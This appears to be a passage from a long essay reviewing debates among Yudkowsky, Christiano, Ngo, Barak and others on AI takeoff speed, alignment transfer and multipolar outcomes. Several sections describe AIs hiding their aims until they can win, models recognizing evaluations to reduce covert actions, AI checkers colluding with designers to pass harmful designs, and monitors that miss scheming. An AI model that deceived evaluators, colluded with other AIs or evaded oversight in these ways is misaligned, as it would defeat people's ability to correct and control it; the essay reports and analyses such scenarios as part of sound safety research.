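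Christiano replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. His list of disagreements began with the distinction Shah had drawn. He wrote that Yudkowsky often switched between saying that people must get alignment right on the first critical try and saying that they can't learn anything about it from earlier experiments. Christiano accepted the first claim and rejected the second. He argued that researchers already had toy models of alignment failures, theoretical questions they couldn't answer, and standards for understanding the inside of a model that they couldn't yet meet, and that they could work on all of these by ordinary trial and error.

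The charge is not entirely fair to *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky says outright that weaker systems provide information. But he gives so many reasons why that information won't be enough that the practical difference is small.

Christiano was not confident that developers would use the opportunity. They can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it before it is too late. He thought this made the problem vastly harder for institutions without making the science much harder.

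He also challenged several steps in Yudkowsky's argument. He expected developers to keep training an AI as its intelligence gradually increases, rather than train a weak one and then suddenly rely on a much more intelligent one. Its alignment would therefore never have to survive one enormous change. He thought developers could also study deception in advance. Failing to solve it would kill them whatever else they had missed, but solving it would let them go on to observe the other problems. And by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, he expected it to greatly speed up alignment research too. The team that needed six weeks to fix a failure might then need only a few days.

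Christiano also thought hiding would be difficult, because developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, and this training would weed out any AI that pretended to be weak. This is a good answer to the fear that AIs will hide their abilities, but a weaker one to the fear that they will hide their aims, since an AI could do its best work on every task and still be waiting for a chance to take over.

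Christiano considered natural selection a weak analogy for training, and preferred animal breeding because breeders choose the traits they want. He thought that humans bred to be friendly and accept correction would probably stay that way across the current range of human behaviour, but that the breeding might plausibly fail at a level very far beyond current human abilities. So even if his preferred analogy holds, success with weaker minds doesn't guarantee success with much stronger ones.

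### Before and After

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares present the argument to general readers as a gap between "Before" and "After". Before, an AI is not powerful enough to kill everyone and can't resist attempts to change its goals. After, it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed.

A supplement on the book's website gives the example of testing whether a colleague named Bob would make a good dictator by making him the mock dictator of a town. The townspeople can still beat him up and take the job away, so his good behaviour is little evidence of what he would do with an army. Researchers might try to trick an AI into thinking it had a real chance to take over. But to know whether the trick resembled the real situation closely enough, they would need a theory of how the AI thinks, which they could not fully test beforehand.

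Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares the problem to space flight. NASA built the Viking 1 lander so that engineers could correct its software by radio after it reached Mars. In November 1982, they sent an update meant to protect its battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. They never regained contact. For the later Mars Observer probe, NASA could draw on earlier missions and well-understood physics, but it lost contact three days before the probe was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was fuel and oxidizer vapour that had leaked and built up during 11 months in space.

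Yudkowsky says NASA's experience brought the mission close to success but did not give the engineers a second attempt. He adds that the change from safe AIs to superintelligence will be much greater than the change from NASA's test chambers to space, and that people understand the inside of an AI far less well than NASA understood space. The comparison shows how careful preparation can fail. It also shows that preparation can be enough, because Viking 1 had operated on the surface of Mars for six years before the faulty update.

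Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, replied in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) and the discussion that followed. He replaced the single Bob with a long series of Bobs. The early ones work as interns, later ones as junior workers and managers, and perhaps eventually as mayors and provincial governors, long before any Bob could rule a country. For the failure to come without warning, every Bob would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other work. Each would also have to care enough about a later model's takeover to be content to wait for it.

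Barak thought this very unlikely. He expected people to see failures that grew larger over time. They might explain these away and still end in disaster, but they would then have had "many shots and missed them all".

A commenter replied that people could fix every failure they saw and still not know whether the last fix had worked. Suppose researchers catch a model scheming, improve their monitoring and retrain it until they catch nothing more. The model may have stopped scheming, or they may have missed a brief thought in which it decides not to consider a takeover because it couldn't win yet. The only full test of the monitoring comes when the model could win, and nobody can repeat that test.

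Barak answered that researchers only need to learn about the next generation of models from the current one. If future systems are larger versions of current ones, researchers can observe which alignment methods get worse as models grow. If superintelligence requires a completely different approach, he thought it was probably further away than people feared.

Another reader remarked that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. A change of conditions is dangerous only if it affects something the machine depends on. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a real chance of taking over is such a change, because it gives the AI a reason to behave differently. Barak thinks that an AI inclined to respond in that way would have shown signs of it earlier. We can't learn how often it would from comparisons with space probes and mock dictators. A review of the book in Lawfare, an American publication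 on law and national security, lists three questions that the authors have not settled, including what happens before the first superhuman AI.

### Models that recognize tests

The story of Bob matters for AI only if models can tell a test from the real thing. Joe Needham and colleagues measured this in their 2025 paper *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to say which were which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate a randomly chosen test example as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one about 83 percent of the time. The human baseline was 92 percent, and guessing would give 50 percent.

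Apollo Research, which tests AIs for deception, worked with OpenAI on a more direct experiment the same year. They trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to think through written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction. On 26 kinds of test unlike its training, the model's rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent, which looks like a good example of alignment carrying over to new situations.

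But o3 often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. The researchers found that this belief made covert actions less common, so they could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognizing the tests. Mistaking such recognition for real improvement is close to the mistake that Yudkowsky in 2021 expected operators to make. The result also supports Christiano, because researchers found the problem in a model far too weak to take over the world and began to measure its effect. Neither study could test whether the remedies researchers develop will work on a much stronger model.

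People were still arguing over this in the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a LessWrong post. The post argued that alignment methods only have to carry over from one model to the next, such as from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, so the methods used on GPT-3 don't have to work on GPT-5.4. One commenter replied that Anthropic's reports gave less assurance about its models as the models improved. The company's checks for hidden misalignment relied substantially on its models lacking the skills to cover it up, and the commenter thought that models were beginning to acquire those skills.

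Small steps make each transfer easier, but they help less with the change in incentives, because two nearly identical models could behave very differently if only the second had a real chance of taking over.

### One critical system or several

The idea of a first critical system may be misleading. Barak objected to treating a takeover as a single event, because it would require several abilities, such as hacking and making biological weapons, which models will probably develop at different times. He expected many models from different companies to spread through the economy, with no clear point when one became a superintelligence. He accepted that if all of them suddenly turned malicious together, they could do enormous damage and possibly kill everyone. Shah had also told Yudkowsky that the case with several powerful AIs was more complicated, and they left it aside.

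The danger might therefore depend on all the AIs in use at a given time. Suppose three companies each run an AI that could not defeat humanity alone but could with the help of the other two. The world might then cross the threshold on a day when nobody releases a new model, because one company gives its existing AI control of more computers. Safety tests on each AI separately could miss this.

Having several systems can make a failure easier or harder to survive. Suppose three systems each have a 10 percent chance of being badly misaligned, and their failures are independent. If even one good system could hold off two bad ones, disaster would require all three to fail, and the chance of that is 0.1 percent. If one bad system were enough to cause a disaster, the chance would be about 27 percent. If similar training had instead given all three the same faults, they would fail together about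 10 percent of the time, as though there were only one.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that 20 superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with one another and not with humanity. If people had one AI check another's designs, he wrote, the two might agree to divide the universe between them. He also argues in *Irretrievability* that a plan to have AIs police one another still gives people only one attempt, because nobody can try again if the whole plan fails.

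Christiano thought early AIs would be too messy for one to verify another's promises by reasoning about its code. He also said that developers need not rely on a checking AI wanting to stop another AI, since they can train the checker to find the most convincing objections to the other AI's proposals. Researchers can practise this now by planting faults in a design and counting how many the checker finds. Testing for collusion would be much harder, because two AIs might have a great deal to gain from colluding only once they are outside the laboratory.

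## Whether takeoff speed decides if multi-agent analysis matters

An abrupt takeoff seems to leave nothing for multi-agent analysis to study, because one AI would pull ahead before any other could matter. The participants did not argue this point directly. They discussed governments and rival developers at length, but usually to predict how people would respond to AI or to estimate how long the first developer would have before others caught up.

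### What governments would do

On September 14, Ngo asked Yudkowsky how he expected governments to react to AI (Ngo and Yudkowsky). Yudkowsky protested that nobody should expect him to know, but by default he expected them not to react. He thought they would prepare for AGI about as well as they had prepared for the 2007 mortgage crisis before any mortgages defaulted. He gave this a probability of more than 50 percent for any single government, such as that of the United States or Britain.

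If governments did react, Yudkowsky expected something like their response to Covid-19, when the FDA stopped hospitals from using their own tests while the official ones were giving bad results. He doubted that anyone could have predicted that particular mistake. The best rule he could offer was that a government will react with "a flabbergasting level of incompetence" and do exactly the wrong thing in some way nobody foresaw.

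Ngo pointed out that someone could draw the opposite lesson from Covid, that governments will restrict a new technology at colossal expense to avoid a small risk of great harm. Yudkowsky found this absurdly optimistic. If it were true, he said, governments would have banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Ngo answered that he was only showing that Yudkowsky had picked the gloomiest interpretation, not making a forecast, and asked what could have led anyone to predict the lockdowns. Yudkowsky, whose main example was Covid, admitted that he had not predicted this very large government response and had expected the virus to spread through everyone.

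Yudkowsky thought governments could at best cooperate as well as the United States and the Soviet Union had, when they installed a direct line between their leaders and avoided steps that might lead to a full nuclear exchange. He doubted that today's governments could set up such a line if it did not already exist. Ngo asked whether this limit would still apply after the world had gone through a century's worth of change in ten years and people were ten times richer. Yudkowsky did not expect such a world to come before AGI killed everyone.

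Soares thought this difference explained much of the disagreement. Ngo imagined governments facing the problem after years of upheaval and a couple of frightening accidents, whereas Yudkowsky imagined them facing it "the day after tomorrow". Takeoff speed affected their political forecasts because it determined what governments would have seen before they had to act.

### Rivals and the pivotal act

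Yudkowsky is interested in rival developers because they impose a time limit on the first group to build AGI. That group can decide not to make its AGI powerful enough to destroy the world, but this helps only until a less careful group builds one too. Scott Alexander's *Practically a Book Review* (2022) describes the group's dilemma as a choice between using its lead to build something that kills everyone and wasting the lead and letting somebody else do so.

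In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others would be able to. An example with invented numbers shows why he cared so much about how many there were. Suppose each developer with such an AI has a 10 percent chance per year of making it too powerful, independently of the rest:

| Developers able to destroy the world | Chance that at least one does so within a year |
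|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 6 | 47% |
| 20 | 88% |

Yudkowsky told Ngo that everyone would be "VASTLY safer" if only two centralized groups could ever build AGI, although he still would not put the chance of survival above 50 percent. In a chat from early September 2021, summarized in MIRI's index to the logs, he also recommended keeping more research closed, which would slow the spread of know-how.

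Yudkowsky's preferred solution was a pivotal act, and he and Ngo discussed what might count as one. In their first conversation, on September 5, Ngo suggested using AI to make a breakthrough in alignment. Yudkowsky replied that this would require an AI to write AI code and model human psychology in detail, and he considered both more dangerous than designing nanomachines. He said he would switch to an act that needed only a proof of some theorem, if anyone could find one. AI can now prove famous theorems, but such an act would also need a theorem whose proof somehow stopped other developers.

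On September 8, Ngo suggested two political uses for AI. It might help monitor every AGI project well enough for the United States and China to cooperate without fearing that the other was secretly racing ahead. Or it might produce evidence alarming enough to make world leaders hold back progress. Yudkowsky thought governments would never agree to such monitoring, or would agree only to a version too weak to work once the know-how had spread. He added that AI would contribute little to it, so people could in principle do it already. He said the second use amounted to superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst ability to try to align.

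In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky said he would accept an AI that performed a pivotal act if it had a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. Ngo objected that the idea of a pivotal act "builds in doom by default", but agreed to accept it for the sake of argument.

The fear behind the pivotal act closely resembles Critch's robust process, in which another participant takes over the role of anyone who stops. In Yudkowsky's version, if one developer gets scared and stops, another carries on and the world ends anyway. He therefore starts from a multi-agent problem, even though he works on single-system alignment. Critch would change the rules under which developers compete. Yudkowsky doubts anyone can do this in time, so he wants one developer to end the competition with a single powerful AI.

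In his view, this also makes alignment harder. If governments could reliably stop the other developers, the first group would not need to use its AI for anything so dangerous. His pessimism about alignment therefore depends partly on his pessimism about politics.

Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed politics much less than alignment. Ngo said that he, and probably Yudkowsky too, had more to contribute on how minds work than on geopolitics, which was also more sensitive to discuss in public. Soares offered to remove sensitive passages before publication, but Yudkowsky was reluctant to cut them because the rest of the debate would then make less sense.

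### Treaties, chips and bombs

Ngo, Yudkowsky and Shulman returned to the subject on October 4. Ngo had written up some political measures that might help, and compared each with something governments had already tried. One was for the United States and China to prevent any other country from becoming a leader in AI.

In Ngo and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky pointed out that treaties on biological weapons had failed. Shulman replied that the treaty had no means of verification because the great powers did not care much about such weapons, and that it allowed "defensive" research basically as bad as the offensive kind. The treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons did include verification, and it worked. He thought the equivalent failure for AI would be countries signing a pleasant statement of safety principles and then all building AGI recklessly. Yudkowsky called this "INCREDIBLY PLAUSIBLE".

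Ngo considered nuclear weapons a more encouraging example. He imagined Yudkowsky in the 1930s predicting that people could build atomic bombs in their back yards 30 years after the first one, and that governments would be too incompetent to stop them. Ngo admitted he could not have refuted this at the time. Yudkowsky agreed that things had gone surprisingly well, but said nobody has an incentive to start a global nuclear war. It also helped that many countries had no uranium to mine and that centrifuges were hard to build outside the most developed countries.

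Yudkowsky said he would be more cheerful about a few great powers controlling AGI if it were more like a bomb in three ways: more powerful AGI brought no more wealth, better software could not reduce the hardware it needed, and the button that destroyed the world was clearly labeled. Ngo remarked that nuclear power also produces wealth. Yudkowsky answered that a nuclear plant has no unmarked dial that yields more money the further it is turned, until it ignites the atmosphere at some unknown setting.

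Ngo cited OpenAI's finding that algorithms had become 44 times more efficient at a fixed task in seven years. If AGI needed 44,000 chips at first and its algorithms improved at that rate, it would need 1,000 after seven years and about 23 after fourteen. Inspectors who might be able to watch every site with 44,000 chips could hardly watch every office with 23.

Yudkowsky accepted that great powers might keep control for the first seven years if they held all the specialized chips, there were no more public computing centres, and AGI had his other two bomb-like features. He worried that a new method as important as deep learning might appear after that, which could force governments to control individual chips. Ngo did not expect another such change. Even without one, the number of developers could rise steeply over the second seven years of a slow takeoff.

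Ngo thought the two powers could put heavy pressure on other countries. For example, he expected that if Britain had tried to block Google's purchase of DeepMind, it would have given in to a serious American effort to dissuade it. Yudkowsky agreed that a narrow global supply chain for chips, which Shulman had also mentioned, might make control more feasible. But he rejected Ngo's more general hope that learning more about how AGI develops would give governments more ways to influence it, because complicated things are not usually easier to govern.

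### Society as a source of harm

The participants mostly discuss society as an input to forecasts, such as regulation or a slow government response, or as a reason to hurry, because of rival developers. In Ngo's proposals, society could also help avert disaster. The participants rarely discuss it as a separate way for things to go wrong.

The clearest example is Yudkowsky's remark that he could imagine economic output falling by 5 percent because language models had learned to file lawsuits and objections to building projects automatically. Every model might do exactly what its user asked. The harm would come from thousands of users obstructing one another through courts and planning offices designed when objections took time to write. Critch describes the same kind of failure on a much larger scale.

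In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky also imagined someone copying a future GPT model and using it to persuade hundreds of millions of susceptible people to give away much of their income. Many regulators fail to stop it, and here too the model might be obeying its owner. He offered both stories as possibilities rather than forecasts, and neither leads to extinction.

Jaan Tallinn came closest to discussing how AIs might deal with one another. Ngo had suggested that an AI could follow rules such as obedience instead of always pursuing the best outcome. Tallinn thought that following rules had more to do with coordination, because people prefer to deal with agents, human or not, that keep rules. Such agents are easier to predict and therefore to trust, and people willingly accept some loss of competence in return. Ngo agreed that trust was a good reason to want such agents, but neither went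 on to ask which kinds of AI could make reliable agreements.

So the participants did see dangers other than a single misaligned AI. Shulman's empty treaty is also a collective failure, because each country might prefer real limits but none creates them. But whenever the participants discussed extinction here, the final cause was an AI that people had failed to align. They did not examine Critch's suggestion that AIs doing roughly what their owners asked might together make the world uninhabitable.

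### What a lead is worth

The usual argument that a fast takeoff produces a single winner depends on how much a developer gains by being first. If capability doubles every *D* months, a lead of *L* months makes the leader 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as the follower. A three-month lead makes the leader about 1.2 times as capable if capability doubles yearly, and 8 times as capable if it doubles monthly.

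| Lead | Doubling every year | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 3 months | 1.2 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 4 | 64 |

The leader's advantage in capability depends on the ratio of its lead time to the time capability takes to double. The argument is therefore partly right, because faster progress makes a given lead more valuable. But if rivals can copy a discovery within a week, the leader will be only about 1.2 times as capable as they are, even if capability doubles every month. A three-month lead with yearly doubling gives about the same advantage.

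The factor alone does not determine who could dominate. A developer eight times as capable as each of ten rivals would still be less capable than all ten combined, if they could cooperate in time. But a factor of 1.2 might be enough if it took an AI past one of Yudkowsky's thresholds, such as being able to hide completely from its operators. On his view, a small lead could therefore be decisive even when progress is slow.

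### A gradual takeoff with one winner

Christiano's own rough timetable shows how a perfectly smooth takeoff could leave one developer far ahead. In it, doublings take six months, then three, then six weeks. If *t* is the number of months since AI took over the work of improving AI, the leader's output follows the curve 12/(12 − *t*). A follower that stays exactly three months behind has an output of 12/(15 − *t*):

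| Months since the leader's AI took over | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 times |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 2 times |
| 10.5 | 8 | 2.7 | 3 times |
| 11.6 | 32 | 3.6 | 9 times |
| Just under 12 | 1,024 | 4 | 257 times |

For nine months, the follower looks like a serious competitor. During the next three, its lag stays the same but its relative position collapses. Anyone who predicted a multipolar future from the first nine months would be wrong, even though the technology had not changed abruptly. But if the leader sold access to its AI or its methods leaked, the follower might catch up during those months and stay level.

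One developer could also win a much slower race by improving faster. Suppose two developers start with equal capability, and one doubles its capability every year while the other triples it. After five years, the faster one is 7.6 times as capable as the slower one. Christiano expected this to be difficult in an industry where many firms were investing hundreds of billions of dollars, but he thought it could still happen.

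Christiano had also argued that a rival with a weaker AI could strike first. Yudkowsky replied that this assumes everyone has already aligned the most powerful AI they can build. If they haven't, the developer with the second-best AI may not be able to use it safely against the developer with the best one. So competition among developers may not produce a balance of power, even if their AIs are nearly equally capable.

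A slow takeoff might also let governments reduce the number of powers, since years of upheaval would give them time to take over laboratories, restrict chips and put pressure on smaller countries. If the United States and China held everyone else back, as Ngo proposed, two powers would remain, or one if either then bought out or defeated the other. A takeoff over a few weeks would give governments no time for any of this.

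### An abrupt takeoff with several winners

Several developers could make the same jump if they were all missing the same piece. In Yudkowsky's story about EfficientZero, another project adapts the method from a published paper into an AI able to learn as it runs. If ten laboratories with similar computers read the paper and try the method in the same month, several might succeed before any of them can stop the rest. A single winner would be more likely if the jump began with a secret method or needed a computer only one company owned.

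Theft could have the same effect, because a thief can copy a trained model's files without repeating the months of research that produced it. If a rival stole the leader's model just before it began to improve itself, both could start from the same point. The rival would still need enough computers to run its copy, and would have to act before the original pulled far ahead. As in Critch's "Flash Economy", a very fast takeoff can stay multipolar if no developer's lead is long compared with the doubling time.

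Even if a single company wins, it might run millions of copies of its model, each with its own task. The experiments with AI teams found that models can behave less safely together than alone, so a company with no competitors left could still have multi-agent problems among its own copies. These problems would matter less if the copies shared the same goals and reasoned so similarly that they acted as one. Researchers can test whether they would before a takeoff, fast or slow.

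Even if one AI wins within hours, other developers will have helped determine which AI it is and how carefully its makers tested it. A company in a race might skip a month of checks because it believes a rival is a month behind. Multi-agent analysis could help prevent that decision, but only before the takeoff. In a continuous takeoff, it might also help people govern the AIs in the years after the crossover.

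### Whether many AIs would restrain one another

MIRI's case against relying on many AIs does not depend on an abrupt takeoff. Yudkowsky expected everyone to die even if many competitors advanced through small improvements.

*AGI Ruin* explains why Yudkowsky expected his 20 superintelligences to leave humanity out of their agreements. Sufficiently intelligent AIs could make agreements by reasoning about one another's code to verify that each would keep its promises, but people can't understand a superintelligence's code well enough to take part. He concluded that any group of such AIs could probably behave like a single agent, even if people thought they had set the AIs against each other.

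When one AI checks another's designs, the designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets a harmful design through. If the checker can verify this commitment, it may approve the design, and both AIs do better than they would by serving people honestly.

The argument is itself multi-agent analysis, since it uses the AIs' goals and their ability to make binding agreements to predict what they will do as a group. It also resembles Critch's production web, in which machines trade with one another until they no longer need people. But Yudkowsky's AIs have the wrong goals from the beginning, while Critch thinks competition could push fairly obedient systems into much the same arrangement.

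Christiano replies that early AIs will be too messy to verify one another's promises. This challenges the argument that AIs would collude at the stage when people would most need them to check each other. By the time AIs can verify promises, people might already have used weaker AIs to improve their safeguards. That benefit depends on a period when AIs are useful as checkers but can't yet collude, and an abrupt takeoff would shorten it.

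AIs might also fail to agree for the same reasons people do. Real AIs might hide information, disagree about who would win a fight, or make threats they later had to carry out, though two that could read each other's code perfectly would have no secrets from each other. Failing to agree would not make humanity much safer, because a war between superintelligences could kill everyone as easily as a deal between them could.

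A more hopeful reply is that if one of the twenty AIs wanted people to survive, it could join the agreement on their behalf. An equal division would give it 5 percent of the resources, far more than people need to live, though it would also have to bargain for a habitable Earth. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, the others should be able to make and keep such a promise. This would help only if somebody had solved single-system alignment for at least one AI, and that AI was still powerful enough for the others to include it. If it was three months behind in Christiano's timetable, it would have a strong bargaining position after nine months and almost none after twelve.

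## What the dispute changed about research priorities

Each time Yudkowsky granted Christiano a slower takeoff for the sake of argument, he added that it would not save anyone. In his response to "Takeoff Speeds", he imagined people using a language model on Twitter to persuade voters in a few developed countries to open their borders and allow more housing. World output would double over four years before AGI ended the world. He wrote, "FINE. SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES." He gave the same answer about a company that might earn money from a superhuman translator for six months before the world ended.

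A week later, Christiano also told Yudkowsky that he worried more about AI than about bioengineering. He said that wiping out humanity with a germ would take a determined and competent effort, which could still fail in many ways. With AI, people could create powerful competitors with different goals by accident, and would have to make a deliberate effort to avoid it. He called this danger "nearly totally orthogonal to takeoff speed", but said fast takeoffs were a big reason why preparing in advance was useful.

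Yudkowsky and Christiano could each justify working on single-system alignment without winning the argument about takeoff, but for different reasons. Yudkowsky thought much of the threat came from AI that hits hard and fast and becomes too strong to adjust, and that a few years of economic growth beforehand would not change that. One participant in a later LessWrong discussion understood him to believe that even a ten-year pause, with AGI available to help with alignment research, would not be enough. Christiano expected extra time to help, so in his view a slower takeoff would improve the odds but not remove the problem.

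Cotra gives speed a much larger role. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), she asks how fast physical technology would advance once AI could do all of scientists' intellectual work, measured in years of progress at the old human pace per calendar year. She thinks different answers to this question underlie disagreements about whether the leading country could impose its will on everyone else, whether misaligned AI could kill everyone, and whether to slow down. For example, if a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons, the leading country could probably dominate the others.

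Cotra's claim conflicts with Christiano's less than it seems to. She includes skeptics who expect no takeoff at all because they think automating science would speed it up only modestly, and whether a takeoff happens clearly matters for the danger. Christiano was comparing takeoffs of different lengths. Even in the version Cotra calls slow, the world goes from automated science to unrecognizable technology within a few years.

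### The work each kind of takeoff favours

Even if the danger is much the same at any speed, the best way to reduce it may differ. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* draws the usual conclusion that the slower the takeoff someone expects, the more they should work on steering governments and companies and the less on settling every technical detail in advance. In a fast takeoff, researchers have to prepare the theory of alignment without trial and error, but whoever builds the first AI controls the whole process and can use the theory without lobbying a government. In a slow takeoff, people can test weaker AIs and bring governments on board, but the outcome depends on competition among many companies and states, with nobody in control.

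Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research made a different argument in 2022, that takeoff speed affects who else will work on alignment. If takeoff is fast, the risk will never look much more obvious than it does today, so people already worried about extinction will do most of the research. If it is slow, ordinary commercial systems will show many of the same faults first, and companies will put many people to work on them. In that case, researchers who start early should look for the parts of the problem this larger workforce will neglect.

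Shlegeris said he had made this mistake himself. He had mostly come to expect a slow takeoff but kept picturing his work as if takeoff would be fast. He now thought companies would use simple versions of several well-known alignment proposals anyway, such as having current models help evaluate new ones. He came to see the proposals partly as forecasts of what developers would do, though he was unsure that developers would develop the methods as far as possible.

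One reader objected that companies fix only the faults their customers notice. If people complain that a news feed shows them too much clickbait, the company changes what the feed rewards. If the feed distorts their view of the world in a way that feels natural to them, nobody complains and the fault stays. Training an AI on human ratings could similarly remove the visible faults and leave the hidden ones, so the risk might be no more obvious in a slow takeoff than in a fast one. Shlegeris replied that people who used slightly misaligned systems every day would notice, and that small catastrophes would make the danger clearer. If companies do neglect hidden faults, early researchers should study those in particular, so the objection does not refute his advice.

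Another reader argued for starting theoretical work early even if takeoff is certain to be slow, because adding researchers can't speed up some kinds of research. If a solution needs ten years of such work and takeoff lasts three years, the work has to start seven years before takeoff begins. The reader added that new ideas also take years to win acceptance, and that every group with a powerful enough computer would have to accept the solution.

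Jan Kulveit, who later led the work on gradual disempowerment, thought the disagreement went beyond takeoff. In *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), he argued that people who expect a jump in one respect tend to expect jumps in others, and end up dividing AIs into weak, harmless ones and strong, lethal ones. If change is continuous, there will be systems in between, such as AIs that try to deceive people but do it badly. He suggested testing a large model throughout its training on "tripwires", tasks meant to reveal deception. The model's deception should not go from obvious to undetectable in a single training step, so developers could catch it, study it, and slow down or stop.

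A reader asked how continuous progress would help if an AI went from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours. Kulveit answered that developers could still stop training at about human level if they had built fast enough oversight, perhaps because a small disaster had frightened them. Another reader replied that the AI might pretend to have stopped improving at that level. The first reader actually expected the rise to take a year or two, but thought even that would make little difference because the problems would be hard and competition would prevent a pause.

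The table sets out what these arguments imply for five kinds of work:

| Work | If takeoff is abrupt | If takeoff is continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment theory | Researchers must finish it before they can test it | Experiments can guide it, but slow parts still need an early start |
| Experiments on current models | They help only if the results carry over to a very different system | They help more, because each model resembles the next, but companies will do the obvious ones |
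| Evaluations | A model may look safe shortly before the jump | Repeated tests can show a dangerous ability growing |
| Policy | Rules must be in force before there is a clear warning | Governments can respond to smaller disasters, though in a much stranger world |
| Institutions | The leading developer's own safeguards matter most | Rules and agreements among many companies and states matter more |

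Kulveit also worried that people could end up powerless, with no idea what was happening in the world, even if developers aligned individual human-level systems almost perfectly. He thought continuity could make this problem worse. He preferred to aim for a future in which no single AI could ever kill everyone, rather than build one that could and hope it would be kind. A critic replied that defenders would then have to stay ahead of hostile AIs in nanotechnology, disease, hacking and much else, while obeying laws and not fully trusting their own AIs. For Kulveit, at least, expecting continuity was a reason to think about many systems and institutions together.

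Davidson's *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* recommended that AI companies track whether software progress is accelerating, test whether AIs can do hard AI research tasks alone, and measure how much more productive AI makes their staff, through surveys and randomized trials. It also recommended that they have outside oversight and strong information security in place by the time the warning signs appear. These recommendations follow from concern about takeoff speed, and they make sense to anyone who thinks an acceleration would be visible before it was complete.

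### What the participants did next

In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time. This was nearly the opposite of what Alexander's rule would predict if it described how people choose their work. Under that rule, MIRI would have kept to theory and Christiano would have moved into policy.

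Yudkowsky was already pessimistic before he and Christiano argued about takeoff. According to MIRI, he said in early September 2021, about a week before that debate began, that the field had made almost no progress on alignment and that he had no promising idea for changing this. He thought success would take some kind of "miracle", and suggested preparing for one by finding exceptional researchers and building the capacity to run large alignment experiments in private.

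Expecting an abrupt takeoff can also be a reason to pursue policy, for someone who has given up on finishing the theory in time. A ban that waits for a clear warning would come too late, so its supporters have to persuade governments beforehand. MIRI staff made such a case to the public in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which appeared on LessWrong in August. They argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone, and that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent it.

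MIRI's conclusion about what to do has changed a great deal since 2021, but it still expects AI with human-level generality to lead quickly to superintelligence, and it makes the same argument for this. One of its examples is Go, where it says programs went from never beating the worst professionals to never losing to the best within a year. Christiano had disputed that example in 2021.

Christiano's work is closer to what Alexander's rule predicts. His Alignment Research Center continued its theoretical work, and in 2022 it started a team to test whether models could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. The team tested GPT-4 before its release and later became METR, an independent nonprofit. In 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He then returned to the Alignment Research Center, and in September 2026 he joined the board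 of OpenAI's nonprofit.

Christiano's path fits his expectations about takeoff, since evaluations are especially useful if dangerous abilities grow gradually. But many people who had never read "Takeoff Speeds" also took up evaluations and policy after ChatGPT and GPT-4 made AI a public issue. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the statement Christiano wrote on joining the OpenAI board, which warned that rapidly accelerating AI could cause an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Takeoff speed is part of that reasoning, since the acceleration creates the urgency, but Yudkowsky could have agreed with the whole statement.

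Of the participants, Cotra has explained most directly how takeoff speed affects her views. She wrote in her 2026 essay that speed had always been central to the disagreement over AI risk and still was. She favoured slowing AI down if that gave people a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before they had to deal with the technology of 2200. This policy argument depends on takeoff being fast enough to need slowing.

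### Christiano's warning of November 2026

In November 2026 Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto hosted by Geoffrey Hinton. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world as humans do now, and that even Donald Trump could not stop them, just as a private citizen could not stop the American military. He thought a takeover would quite likely kill many people, but his definition did not require deaths. He put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

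A few days later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

Christiano's forecast of when transformative AI will arrive has changed enormously since early 2022, when he gave it only a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2040. His account of how it would happen has changed much less. His main short-term worry is that AI is automating more and more of its own development, which will then speed up, much as in his crossover argument. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the dates, Christiano might have described nearly the same world in 2016.

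The new dates fit badly with Christiano's old test. Suppose superintelligence arrives in late 2027 and world output doubles during 2028. On the International Monetary Fund's figures, output will have grown by only about 10 percent over the previous three years, so no four-year doubling will have come first. This takeoff would be fast by the definition in "Takeoff Speeds". It could still be continuous in the sense he cared about, because people have watched AI take over parts of AI research for years.

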